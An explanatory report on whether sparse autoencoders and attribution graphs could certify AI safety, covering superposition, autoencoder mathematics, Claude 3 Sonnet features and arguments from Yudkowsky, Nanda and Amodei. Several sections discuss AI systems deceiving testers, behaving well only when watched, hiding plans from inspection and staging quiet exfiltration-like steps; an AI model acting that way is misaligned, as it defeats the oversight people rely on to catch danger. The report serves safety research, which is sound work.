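# Could sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs certify that an AI is safe?

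## Why researchers hoped to check an AI by reading its network

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of neural networks' internal computations to explain, and ideally predict, what the networks do. Two of its methods are sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into a large dictionary of readable units, and attribution graphs, which trace how those units combine to produce a particular output. Researchers developed both for language models between 2023 and 2025, and safety was a large part of the appeal. If people could read what a powerful AI system was computing, they might be able to certify it, meaning they would have good grounds to believe it will not cause a catastrophe when used as intended.

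Reading the network is necessary because nobody writes the program it runs. Developers design a training process, which produces the program as a mass of numbers. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) observe in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers can train a model without understanding the mechanisms it learns, and almost always do. These mechanisms can be strange even when the task is trivial. A small transformer trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) learned to use a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect.

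### What a transformer computes

The language models in this report are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a likely token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

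Layers pass information to later layers through the vector at each token, which every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the "residual stream". At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

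A layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. To see why a model needs it, take a transformer with no layers at all: it has only the current token to go on, so the most it can learn is something like the fact that "Obama" often follows "Barack". An attention head removes that limit. For each token i, the head assigns weights to the tokens up to that point, with the weights adding up to one, and then copies over a mix of information in those proportions. What it adds to the stream at token i is

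Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · M · xⱼ

where xⱼ is the stream at token j, Aᵢⱼ is the weight on token j, and the matrix M determines what the head picks up there and how it writes it down. Where a head looks and what it carries are therefore separate matters, and a picture of A shows only where it looks.

The other part, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), works on one token at a time. Each of its neurons takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes it through a simple non-linear function, and writes the result back, scaled, into the stream. A common textbook choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. One MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons that have already written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one, and as many again will read from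 it in later layers.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from a given input to its output. Anyone with a copy of the model can record all of them, whereas no neuroscientist can record all the activity in a brain. But researchers still lack a way to tell what the numbers mean.

### Why single neurons are a poor guide

The obvious way to work out what a network's parts mean is to record what makes each neuron fire. This sometimes works in image models, where researchers have found neurons for curves and for dog heads, but it mostly fails in large language models. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons with one clean meaning seem rare in language models. Many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues note that attention heads have the same problem.

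The standard explanation combines two hypotheses. The linear representation hypothesis is that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, which need not align with any one neuron. If two of these concepts, usually called features, are present with strengths x₁ and x₂, and their directions are W₁ and W₂, the activation is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂. The classic evidence is that subtracting the word vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen".

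The superposition hypothesis is the further claim that models store more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so when one feature is active, others appear slightly active too. This interference reduces accuracy, but only slightly when features are sparse, i.e. rarely active, because sparse features are seldom active at the same time. Many features of text are very sparse. For example, Elhage and colleagues point out that language models know about some of their paper's own authors, who are presumably mentioned less than once in a million tokens.

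For example, a network can represent chess, Portuguese and tax law in two dimensions by giving them directions that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle: chess (1, 0), Portuguese (−0.5, 0.87) and tax law (−0.5, −0.87). It stores a text by adding up the directions of the concepts in it. To read a concept back, it multiplies each of the two stored numbers by the matching number in that concept's direction, adds the products, and applies the ReLU.

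| Concepts in the text | Stored pair | Chess, read back | Portuguese, read back | Tax law, read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Portuguese and tax law | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model recovers a concept perfectly when it appears alone. A chess text, for example, gets raw scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU sets the two negative scores to zero. For a Portuguese tax form, the model recovers the right two concepts at half strength. For a Portuguese article on the taxation of chess prizes, which combines all three concepts, it recovers nothing, but this matters very little if such articles are extremely rare.

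A reader who doesn't know the three directions sees only the pair of numbers. The first number goes up for chess and down for both Portuguese and tax law. The second doesn't change for chess, but goes up for one of the other two and down for the other. Neither number has a meaning of its own, although the scheme is orderly. The reader has to recover the directions first, and a real model has thousands of dimensions and an unknown number of concepts. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find those directions automatically.

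Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in small networks with artificial data, where they knew the true features because they had made them up. When they gave a network five dense features and two dimensions, it kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, it stored extra ones at overlapping angles. They said it was "very unclear" what carries over to real networks, though the pattern does fit the polysemantic neurons that people find there. The overlap also remains a practical problem. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, July 2025) still treated interference as a central issue in getting from explaining one example to reasoning about a model in general.

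The same 2022 paper connects this work to safety. Elhage and colleagues wanted to be confident that a model will never, for example, deliberately deceive, and the most promising approach they could see was to list every feature in it. A complete list would let researchers claim that "no feature does this" and catch dangers that nobody had thought to look for. They also noted that a model with knowledge of the world will have features for deception, just as a novelist understands deception, so the absence of such features is the wrong thing to hope for. The useful claim would be that the deception features play no part in certain of the model's circuits, and that requires knowing how features are connected as well as what they are.

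### The case for looking inside

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000, pressed especially hard for such a strong guarantee. Its research scientists expect smarter-than-human AI to result in an "unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops it this decade, according to MIRI's *The Problem* (2024). Yudkowsky gave the fullest list of reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a set of numbered arguments on MIRI's website.

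One of those arguments determines what kind of system a certificate would have to cover. Yudkowsky argued that if a careful laboratory builds a safe AI, a less careful one will build an unsafe AI some months or a couple of years later unless something changes. Someone therefore has to use an AI for a "pivotal act", a single large action that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs, though he does not advocate this and offers it only as a mild overestimate of the power required. *Pivotal act*, an entry in the AI alignment wiki Arbital, defines the term more broadly as any action that decisively improves humanity's long-run prospects, such as running uploaded human researchers at enormous speed, but not curing cancer. Under either definition, an AI weak enough to be harmless could not perform a pivotal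 act, so the system that needs checking is one that could kill everybody if the check were wrong.

MIRI would have preferred to design AI that people could understand from the start. Partly to find forms of cognition that would allow this, it ran a mostly unpublished research programme from 2017 that looked for new foundations for AI without gradient descent, the trial-and-adjust procedure that trains today's networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the field or the theory.

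If nobody can design a transparent mind, the remaining option is to train an opaque one in the ordinary way and then inspect it. MIRI's leaders never sounded keen on this. In a September 2021 chat, published as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021), Yudkowsky predicted that Chris Olah, who led much of the interpretability work described above, would get far too little done far too late. He also called Olah exceptional for being on a path to anything important at all. Until about 2023, MIRI still put more hope in some technical solution than in governments agreeing to stop frontier AI development. It now puts more hope in such an agreement, and its *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) restates its call for a global halt.

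Yudkowsky's reason for inspecting an AI, rather than only testing it, is that an AI that understands its own situation well can choose outputs that deceive the testers, including about whether it has that understanding. Training has the same problem because it also scores outputs. A system may score well because it has the right aims, or because behaving well serves different aims for now.

Testing is good evidence about AI systems that cannot tell when they are being tested, but that evidence weakens as systems learn to tell, and those are the systems people worry about. Suppose, using invented figures, that a trustworthy system passes a given test 99% of the time. If a deceptive system recognises the test and also passes 99% of the time, even a thousand passes leave the odds between the two unchanged. If the deceptive system slips up more often and passes only 90% of the time, each independent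 pass multiplies the odds in favour of trustworthiness by 1.1, and fifty passes in a row multiply them by more than a hundred.

Timing is another problem. Testers can safely make mistakes only with systems too weak to do lasting harm, and Yudkowsky expects many failures to appear only in stronger ones. Deceiving the programmers is one of these late failures. If it emerges about midway through the sequence of such problems, he reasons, then around half of them first appear after systems have begun to hide things.

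One anonymous participant in the 2021 discussion disagreed, thinking it very unlikely that a system would follow human wishes at every lower level of capability and then stop at some higher one. There would be signs beforehand, the participant argued, and attentive developers would catch them. Yudkowsky replied that training the bad behaviour out of a weak system would not keep it out of a strong one, and that concealment is a useful strategy in its own right for a very intelligent system. In *AGI Ruin* he says that researchers could provoke the late problems early, in the laboratory, if they foresee the right ones, manage to produce them, and find remedies that still work later, but he thinks this would be hard. None of this is experimental evidence, and his claim that the early signs will mislead is much stronger than the case for inspection requires. That case requires only that a clean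 test record could come from either a safe system or one that is waiting to misbehave.

So the next place to look is inside the network, but Yudkowsky found the tools of the day hopeless for this. In item 25 of *AGI Ruin*, he complains that interesting graphs of where a transformer layer focuses its attention don't help answer the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" He was right about those graphs. They show the attention weights A, but not what information the head carries or what the rest of the network does with it. Sharkey and colleagues also cite research showing that attention patterns can often mislead.

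But he wrote that in June 2022, before the methods this report examines. *Toy Models of Superposition* appeared three months later. In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer transformer (*Towards Monosemanticity*), and attribution graphs for large production models followed in 2025. These methods try to read the content of the activations, which an attention picture omits, so item 25 cannot be taken as a judgment of them, though the question it raises still applies to them in full.

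## What a certificate of safety would have to establish

A certificate of safety consists of evidence and argument that justify the belief that an AI will not cause a catastrophe in its intended use. It doesn't have to be a mathematical proof, and it can leave some risk, as long as there are good grounds for thinking the risk is as small as the developers claim. The intended use matters because an AI that is harmless as a chatbot may be lethal in charge of a biology laboratory. The belief has to be justified as well as true, so an AI that happens to be safe has no certificate if nobody has good reason to think it is safe.

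Interpretability can be very useful without meeting this standard. Its easiest use is finding problems. If researchers notice a suspicious feature and then catch the model misbehaving, they have shown that it has a flaw, however much of the network they failed to read. Certifying that the model is safe is harder because they would have to show that they hadn't missed anything dangerous.

A good tool can also raise the odds of catching a dangerous model. Suppose, with invented figures, that one model in ten is dangerous, and that a scan flags 80% of the dangerous ones and none of the safe ones. A model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous, down from 10%, so the scan is worth having for any developer. But the 2% depends on the 80% detection rate, which someone would have to measure on dangerous models of the same kind, including models that act to avoid detection.

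Developers might instead use the scan as one of several defences. If three defences each miss 20% of dangerous models and their misses are independent, together they will miss 0.8%. If all three miss the same models, together they will still miss 20%. So a certificate based on several defences needs evidence about how often they miss the same models, which is harder to get than evidence about each one alone.

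### Three published standards

Yudkowsky's standard is surprisingly low. In *AGI Ruin*, on MIRI's website, he writes that he would accept a powerful AI that carries out a pivotal task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He does not ask for proof, certainty, or an AI that shares human values exactly. He expects that anyone who could get the chance of killing everybody below near-certainty could probably get it under 5% with slightly more effort.

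He demands a lot of the evidence, though. He wants "justifiable cause to believe" that an AI capable of a pivotal act will not kill literally everyone. Developers also have to get this right on what he calls the first critical try, the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everybody if its aims are wrong. He thinks that with unlimited retries, people would work out within a hundred years which ideas succeed.

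Even a risk below 50% would be hard to establish by ordinary testing. A system that killed a billion people half the time would get through five independent trials without doing so only 3% of the time, so five clean trials would be respectable evidence that the risk is under 50%. For a rocket engine, five trials is a small test programme. But the developers of a pivotal AI can't risk failing even one, so all their evidence has to come from other systems, from safer conditions, or from examining the AI's internals.

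Neel Nanda, who then led Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, suggested a much higher number in 2025. He said a safeguard against superintelligent AI would count as highly reliable if it had "maybe" a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. He added that the exact definition wasn't key to his argument, which was that neither interpretability nor tests of behaviour will achieve high reliability without fundamental breakthroughs. He had earlier believed that interpretability was a realistic route to such safeguards.

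Yudkowsky's figure is the total risk from running the AI, while Nanda's is how often a safeguard works when a catastrophe would otherwise happen. If an AI has a 10% chance of attempting a catastrophe that would succeed unless stopped, a safeguard that works half the time cuts the risk to 5%. That risk is well within Yudkowsky's limit, but the safeguard's 50% success rate is far short of Nanda's figure. If the attempt is nearly certain, as Yudkowsky expects, the same safeguard only just meets his limit.

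In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was aiming for interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The long-run aspiration was a "brain scan" with a high probability of finding a wide range of faults, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. He imagined developers alternating scans with training, as doctors alternate scans with treatment. He would bet strongly on a sophisticated and reliable version within five to ten years, but he worried that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027.

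Meeting that goal would be a big achievement, but it would not produce a certificate. Amodei put no figure on "reliably" or "most", and a scan that found ninety-nine problems out of a hundred would meet the goal even if the one it missed killed people. He acknowledged that this was "not an all-or-nothing matter" and wrote that each advance improves the chances of a good outcome.

Since then Anthropic has mostly described interpretability as one kind of evidence among several. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei says that Anthropic uses it in audits before release. He describes it as one of several independent ways to make a model safe. In its public safety roadmap in May 2026, Anthropic promised systematic alignment assessments that would incorporate interpretability findings, with a target date of 1 October. On 19 October it reported that all its recent system cards,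 the documents it publishes about its models, now include such evidence. It also retired the broader alignment goal that included this promise while it considers which goals would work best. The roadmap doesn't list detecting most problems by 2027 as a goal, so it contains no progress report on that.

The research agenda behind the goal has changed too. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had moved substantially away from its long-term attempt to understand models fully, and now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey did not announce that the 2027 goal had failed. The reasons given include that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and that investigators need to explain real instances of bad behaviour. These reasons make interpretability more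 urgent, but they prioritise explaining particular events over understanding models completely.

### The plan to list every feature

Researchers once planned to guarantee a model's safety by understanding it completely. They would list every feature in the model and check that none was dangerous, an idea that came to be called "enumerative safety". Elhage and colleagues wanted the list because it would supply a "universal quantifier", the "for all" of logic, over the units of the network's computation.

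They also argued that listing all the features and undoing superposition are the same problem. Anyone who knew every feature's direction could, with high probability, unfold the model's activations into those of a larger network in which each feature has its own neuron. They saw three ways to solve the problem: train models without superposition, find the features after training, or adjust the training so that the features are easier to find afterwards.

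Sparse autoencoders find features after training, which has the great advantage of not affecting the model's performance, but nobody knows how many features they should find. In a network with one feature per neuron, the search would be complete once every neuron had been checked, but a dictionary of features has no such stopping point. Elhage and colleagues thought that for a large model, the search might have to produce something a thousand or more times larger than what it started from.

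*Interpretability Dreams* (Olah, 2023) explains why a safety argument needs the "for all". Machine learning results are normally averages over some distribution of inputs, but the claim that a model will never lie covers every input, including ones unlike anything in its training. One lie in a billion inputs barely changes the average but makes the claim false. Researchers can't test every input, but a complete set of features might give them something finite to check instead.

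Olah called the plan a "north star" with a significant chance of not working. It depends on solving superposition and on scaling the analysis to very large models, and even then he thought it "very unclear" how to define the deliberate failures that matter most. A complete list of features would still not show how the model uses its deception features. Attribution graphs are meant to trace that use.

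### The argument in five premises

With a dictionary of features and a way to trace their effects, inspectors could examine a powerful model, find nothing dangerous, and certify that it is safe to use. That conclusion follows only if five things are true.

| Premise | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Coverage | The features capture everything in the model that could contribute to a catastrophe. |
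| Meaning | Each feature has one stable meaning, and the inspectors have it right. |
| Faithfulness | The mechanism that the inspectors trace is the one the original model uses. |
| Absence | If the inspectors find no danger in what they have read, there is none in it. |
| Transfer | The result holds for the stronger system, in the situations it will meet. |

Coverage fails if the dangerous computation is in activity that the features leave out. Nanda asks whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model to be sure they hadn't missed something, and nobody knows. A percentage may be the wrong measure, since a plan that matters only once could take up very little of the model's activity. Researchers could avoid this problem by running only the part of the model they can explain, but that part would have to do the job well enough to be worth running.

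Even with full coverage, the inspectors could misread the features. Olah gives an example from image models, where the layer just before the one that detects dog heads has detectors for snouts, fur and eyes. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained to read one property from the activations, will find a "dog head detector" in that earlier layer, although the model has not yet put the parts together. The label fits the examples but is wrong about what the model has there. The problem could be worse with words and ideas, particularly if Yudkowsky is right that a powerful AI's concepts will be too alien to translate. Olah also points out that if there are too many features for people to label and AI systems do it for them, the inspectors have to trust those systems.

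The small network that does modular addition with a Fourier transform shows why faithfulness is a separate requirement. Someone who assumed that it adds the two numbers and takes the remainder would have predicted its correct answers perfectly. Being wrong about the method hardly matters in arithmetic, where both methods give the same answers, but it matters a great deal if the two mechanisms are "helps because it wants to help" and "helps because it is being watched", which produce the same behavior on every input where somebody is watching.

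To establish that a dangerous computation is absent, inspectors have to know what one looks like, and it may consist of steps that each look innocent. They wouldn't be alarmed to find that a model can estimate how long an engineer will be away, copy a file and word a polite email, since a good assistant needs to do all three. They also have to examine the model on the right inputs. And if developers have already trained the model until their detector stopped finding bad thoughts, it may find none partly because the remaining ones are harder to detect, as Yudkowsky warns.

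A certificate would also have to apply to the system that is deployed, not just the one that was tested. Yudkowsky objects that catching a medium-strength system plotting does not tell anyone how to build a strong one that doesn't plot. Inspecting the strong system before use would help, and anyone who holds a copy of it can do so. But these methods read activations, which exist only while the model is processing something, so the inspectors would still have to generalise from the inputs they chose to the ones the system will meet. Elhage and colleagues made the same point about their own programme, saying that statements about safety need explanations that hold for the full range of inputs and beyond it.

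### What the arithmetic can and cannot supply

It is tempting to skip the premises and just count successes. If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, we can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. If the rate were higher, n trials would pass without a failure less than 5% of the time.

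It takes about 3,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that a safeguard fails less than 0.1% of the time, and so succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. For Nanda's figure, each trial would be an attempted catastrophe that the safeguard has to stop. Researchers could stage that many attempts in a laboratory, but if the AI can tell staged attempts from real ones, the formula bounds only the failure rate in staged attempts. Even if the safeguard did stop 99.9% of real attempts, an AI that kept trying would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once in a thousand independent attempts.

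The same limit applies to inspection. If researchers trace the model's reasoning on 3,000 randomly chosen prompts and find no sign of danger, they can conclude that such signs would show up on fewer than about one in a thousand prompts of that kind. They would have only a 0.3% chance of encountering a plot that comes into play on one prompt in a million. For the first critical try, n is one, and by the exact formula a success rules out only failure rates above 95%. That evidence also comes after someone has decided to run the system.

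If each of the five premises has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or 59%. To raise that chance to 99.9%, each premise would need to be about 99.98% likely. The premises probably aren't independent, since a dictionary that leaves a lot out will also tend to give unfaithful traces. Without independence, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 50% to 90% if each is 90% likely.

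A figure of 59% would meet the numerical threshold in Yudkowsky's standard, since it leaves at most a 41% chance of disaster. It would not meet the standard itself, because the 90% is made up. Nobody has measured the probability that a dictionary captures everything dangerous in a model, and the product of five guesses is still a guess. The calculation does show that high confidence in each step can leave only modest confidence in the conclusion, and that strengthening the strongest premise does little good while another is weak.

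The other 41% is the chance that this argument fails, not the chance that the system is dangerous. An AI can be safe even if an argument for its safety is bad. Suppose the premises have a 59% chance of holding, and the AI has an 80% chance of being safe if they don't. The overall chance that it is safe is then 59% plus 80% of 41%, or about 92%. The 80% has to come from somewhere other than the inspection, and people disagree enormously about it. Yudkowsky would put it close to zero for a pivotal AI built with today's methods. Whatever the figure, a failed certificate removes one reason for confidence but doesn't settle whether the AI is safe.

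Companies defending a real decision avoid relying on a single chain like this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment in its models is very unlikely. It offers four separate grounds: experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, the details of these models' training, and the results of its alignment assessment. If one ground turned out to be worthless, the others would still provide some support, so the case is sturdier than a chain of five premises. But each ground supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and the report's listed limitations include the possibilities that models notice tests more often than Anthropic believes and that relevant traits change suddenly with scale.

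### Whether the standard is fair

It would be wrong to call interpretability research a failure for not producing a safety certificate, because few of its researchers set out to produce one. Olah described a distant hope and gave it a good chance of failing, and Amodei's goal for 2027 was to detect most problems. Some researchers have tried to use sparse autoencoders to derive mathematical bounds on a model's behaviour, but that was never the main purpose of the work.

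Still, critics were not the only ones to set this target. Elhage and colleagues wanted confidence that models will never do certain things, and Olah repeated the "never" a year later. Amodei called it "basically unacceptable" for humanity to be totally ignorant of how very powerful and autonomous systems work. Anyone deciding whether to switch on such a system needs to know whether the inspection establishes that it is safe, regardless of what the inspectors set out to achieve.

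Nanda's version of the fairness complaint is aimed at some people's argument that only interpretability can give reliable assurance, because a deceptive AI can fake its behaviour but would find it much harder to fake its thoughts. He calls this an "isolated demand for rigor" because they hold behavioural tests to a strict standard but excuse interpretability, which has deep problems even when the model isn't trying to hide anything. He is right, and the remedy is to apply the same standard to both. Behavioural tests fail it too, for the reasons Yudkowsky gives, so interpretability's failure to certify safety is no reason to go back to testing alone.

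Nanda recommends combining imperfect methods. Behavioural testers could edit a model's written reasoning so that it appears to have concluded that it is not being tested, or question many copies separately and look for inconsistencies. Interpretability would add evidence that tends to fail in different ways from behavioural evidence. He thinks the combination could help a lot with systems that are powerful but not yet superintelligent, where even an unreliable check makes deception riskier for the AI. Anthropic already makes a similar argument about its current models. Its roadmap describes the risk of catastrophic sabotage as "very low (though not negligible)", based on alignment assessments and monitoring together.

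## How sparse autoencoders work and what they found in production models

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. It rewrites each vector of activations as a sum of a few directions from its dictionary. The activations aren't labeled with concepts, so researchers find out after training what each direction, or feature, responds to.

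### From activations to features

Researchers first collect activations. They choose a place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer, run the model on a large body of text, and save the activation vector at each token. Bricken and colleagues, for example, ran a small model on 40 million passages, saved the activations at 250 tokens in each, and shuffled them so that every batch of training data would cover many subjects.

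Call one of these vectors x. The autoencoder encodes it by working out how active each feature is:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of weights for feature i, one for each number in x. The dot means multiplying each weight by its matching number and adding up the products. The bias bᵢ is a constant that makes the feature easier or harder to activate. Because of the ReLU, a feature is either off or active to some positive degree.

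The autoencoder then decodes, which means trying to rebuild x from the active features:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, c is a constant vector, and x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. The difference x − x̂ is the reconstruction error.

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to make the following quantity as small as possible, averaged over all the saved vectors:

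‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the squared length of the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty for using features, and λ sets its weight. The factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the direction, stops the autoencoder from avoiding the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula. Bricken and colleagues had prevented the same problem by fixing every direction's length at one.

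The sparsity penalty is necessary because the dictionary usually has far more directions than x has numbers, so there are infinitely many ways to write x as a sum of them. It favours sums with little total activity. Finding the sparsest sum is computationally intractable in general, and the autoencoder only approximates it in a single step. Bricken and colleagues thought this weakness had an advantage, because a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself cannot read. The encoder is built much like one of the model's own MLP layers, so it should have similar abilities.

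### A worked example

Nothing in the formula mentions concepts, so it isn't obvious why training should find any. The two-dimensional network from earlier, which stores chess, Portuguese and tax law as directions pointing to the corners of a triangle, makes the reason visible. Consider three possible dictionaries for it:

- The axis dictionary has four features, pointing right, left, up and down. Using it amounts to reading the two stored numbers directly.
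- The concept dictionary has three features, one for each concept's direction.
- The extended dictionary has those three and a fourth for Portuguese tax forms, pointing to (−1, 0).

With suitable encoder weights, each dictionary can exactly reconstruct the model's activations on all the texts below, so the dictionaries' losses differ only in the sparsity penalty. Because every direction has length one, this penalty is λ times the sum of the feature activations.

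| Text | Stored pair | Activity, axis dictionary | Activity, concept dictionary | Activity, extended dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Portuguese | (−0.5, 0.87) | 1.37 | 1 | 1 |
| Tax law | (−0.5, −0.87) | 1.37 | 1 | 1 |
| Portuguese tax form | (−1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Representing a Portuguese text takes 0.5 of "left" and 0.87 of "up" from the axis dictionary, but only one feature from the concept dictionary. If the three single-concept texts are equally common, the concept dictionary has lower total activity as long as Portuguese tax forms make up less than about a fifth of the texts. A preference for low activity can therefore lead to features that match concepts, provided that the concepts rarely occur together.

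The network stores the Portuguese tax form as (−1, 0). Suppose the concept dictionary's encoder weights are (1, 0) for chess, (−1, 0.58) for Portuguese and (−1, −0.58) for tax law, with no biases. The weighted sums are then −1, 1 and 1. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, and the decoder adds the Portuguese and tax law directions to get (−1, 0) back. The autoencoder recovers both concepts at full strength, while the network's own scheme recovered them at half strength, because the autoencoder's encoder weights don't have to match its directions. Bricken and colleagues found that this difference between weights and directions helps real autoencoders distinguish similar features.

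The extended dictionary has the lowest training loss, even though the network has no separate direction for Portuguese tax forms. Training can therefore favor a feature for a combination of concepts when the dictionary has room for more features. This is one reason to be careful about treating every feature as a unit that the model itself uses.

The sparsity penalty also makes the autoencoder slightly understate how active features are. If the chess feature has activity f on a chess text, training minimises (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2 rather than at the accurate value of 1. Templeton and colleagues believed this "shrinkage" did significant harm, and several later designs avoid it.

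### The test on a one-layer model

Anthropic's researchers first hoped to train models without superposition. They got models in which only one neuron was active at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues explain why with a small example. Suppose four kinds of text are equally common, each with its own next word, and the model has one neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for the first kind, the model predicts that word perfectly and guesses among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the kinds, the model always guesses between two words, and the average loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training minimizes loss, so it produces the neuron that fires for two kinds of text.

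That left finding the features after training. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken and colleagues tried this on their one-layer transformer, which had 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features and focused on one with 4,096.

One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. No neuron resembles it; the closest one responds to a mixture of non-English languages. When the researchers switched the feature off, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text. The autoencoder's training uses no information about what the model does with its activations, so this effect is independent evidence that the feature is part of how the model works. The researchers also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point,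 and its dictionary contained a feature whose activity had a correlation of 0.91 with the first one's.

The researchers picked the Arabic feature because software can recognise the script, which made it an easy case. To find out about typical features, they had Adam Jermyn, a co-author, rate a random selection of features and neurons without knowing which were which. Jermyn looked at examples from across each one's range of activity, because a neuron with several meanings can appear to have only one in the texts that activate it most strongly. Each rating was out of 14 and covered Jermyn's confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the texts and the words that the feature or neuron made more likely. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that Jermyn typically couldn't form a hypothesis about what a neuron represented.

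The difference is large, but it comes from one rater's judgments of 162 features and neurons. A larger automated test found a smaller difference in the same direction. Anthropic's model Claude wrote an explanation of each feature and neuron, then used it to guess which words that feature or neuron would promote. Its guesses were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% by chance.

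The researchers also replaced the neurons' activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the rest of the model on it. The model kept 79% of the improvement in prediction that the MLP layer provides, so the readable features captured much of what the layer contributes to prediction. Working in parallel, Cunningham and colleagues reported similar results on a six-layer model in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). None of these models was capable of anything dangerous, however, and nobody knew whether the method would work on a model that people used.

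### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, in the version then in public use. They trained the autoencoders on the residual stream at one layer, halfway through the model. The residual stream is narrower than an MLP layer, so training on it takes less compute, and they expected the middle of the model to hold its more abstract concepts.

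The researchers trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. To decide how long to train the largest, they measured how the loss fell in smaller runs as they used more computing power, and found a pattern regular enough to extrapolate. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token, which is less than one in 100,000 for the largest dictionary.

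The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. This means the squared reconstruction errors added up to at most 35% of the total squared distance between the activation vectors and their average. The dictionaries were incomplete in other ways too, and many features in the larger ones never fired. But some of the features that did fire were far more sophisticated than any in the one-layer model.

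### Testing the Golden Gate Bridge feature

The best-known feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. To test how specific it was, Templeton and colleagues took about 1,000 pieces of text that activated it to varying degrees and had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well each matched the proposed description. Opus gave a 0 if the bridge was irrelevant to the text, a 1 or 2 for looser connections, and a 3 if the description cleanly fitted the words that activated the feature. Texts that activated the feature strongly scored very well. Weaker activation often came from other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges or tourist attractions.

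*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the time when this feature is active, the text has nothing to do with the bridge. This is compatible with the scores, since a feature can be weakly active much more often than it is strongly active. Templeton and colleagues argue that strong activity matters most because it has the largest effect on the model's behaviour. That is a reasonable defence of the feature's name, but an inspector who inferred from weak activity that the model was processing something about the bridge would often be wrong.

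The researchers found it harder to measure the opposite error, where the text is about the bridge but the feature does not activate. As a basic check, they gave the model the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. In every language they tried, the Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation of any feature. It also activated on photographs of the bridge, even though they had trained the autoencoder only on text.

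Next, they tested whether the feature affects what the model does. Steering is the standard way to do this. They ran the model as usual up to the middle layer, computed the feature's activity, and replaced it with a value v of their choosing:

x′ = x + (v − fᵢ(x)) · dᵢ

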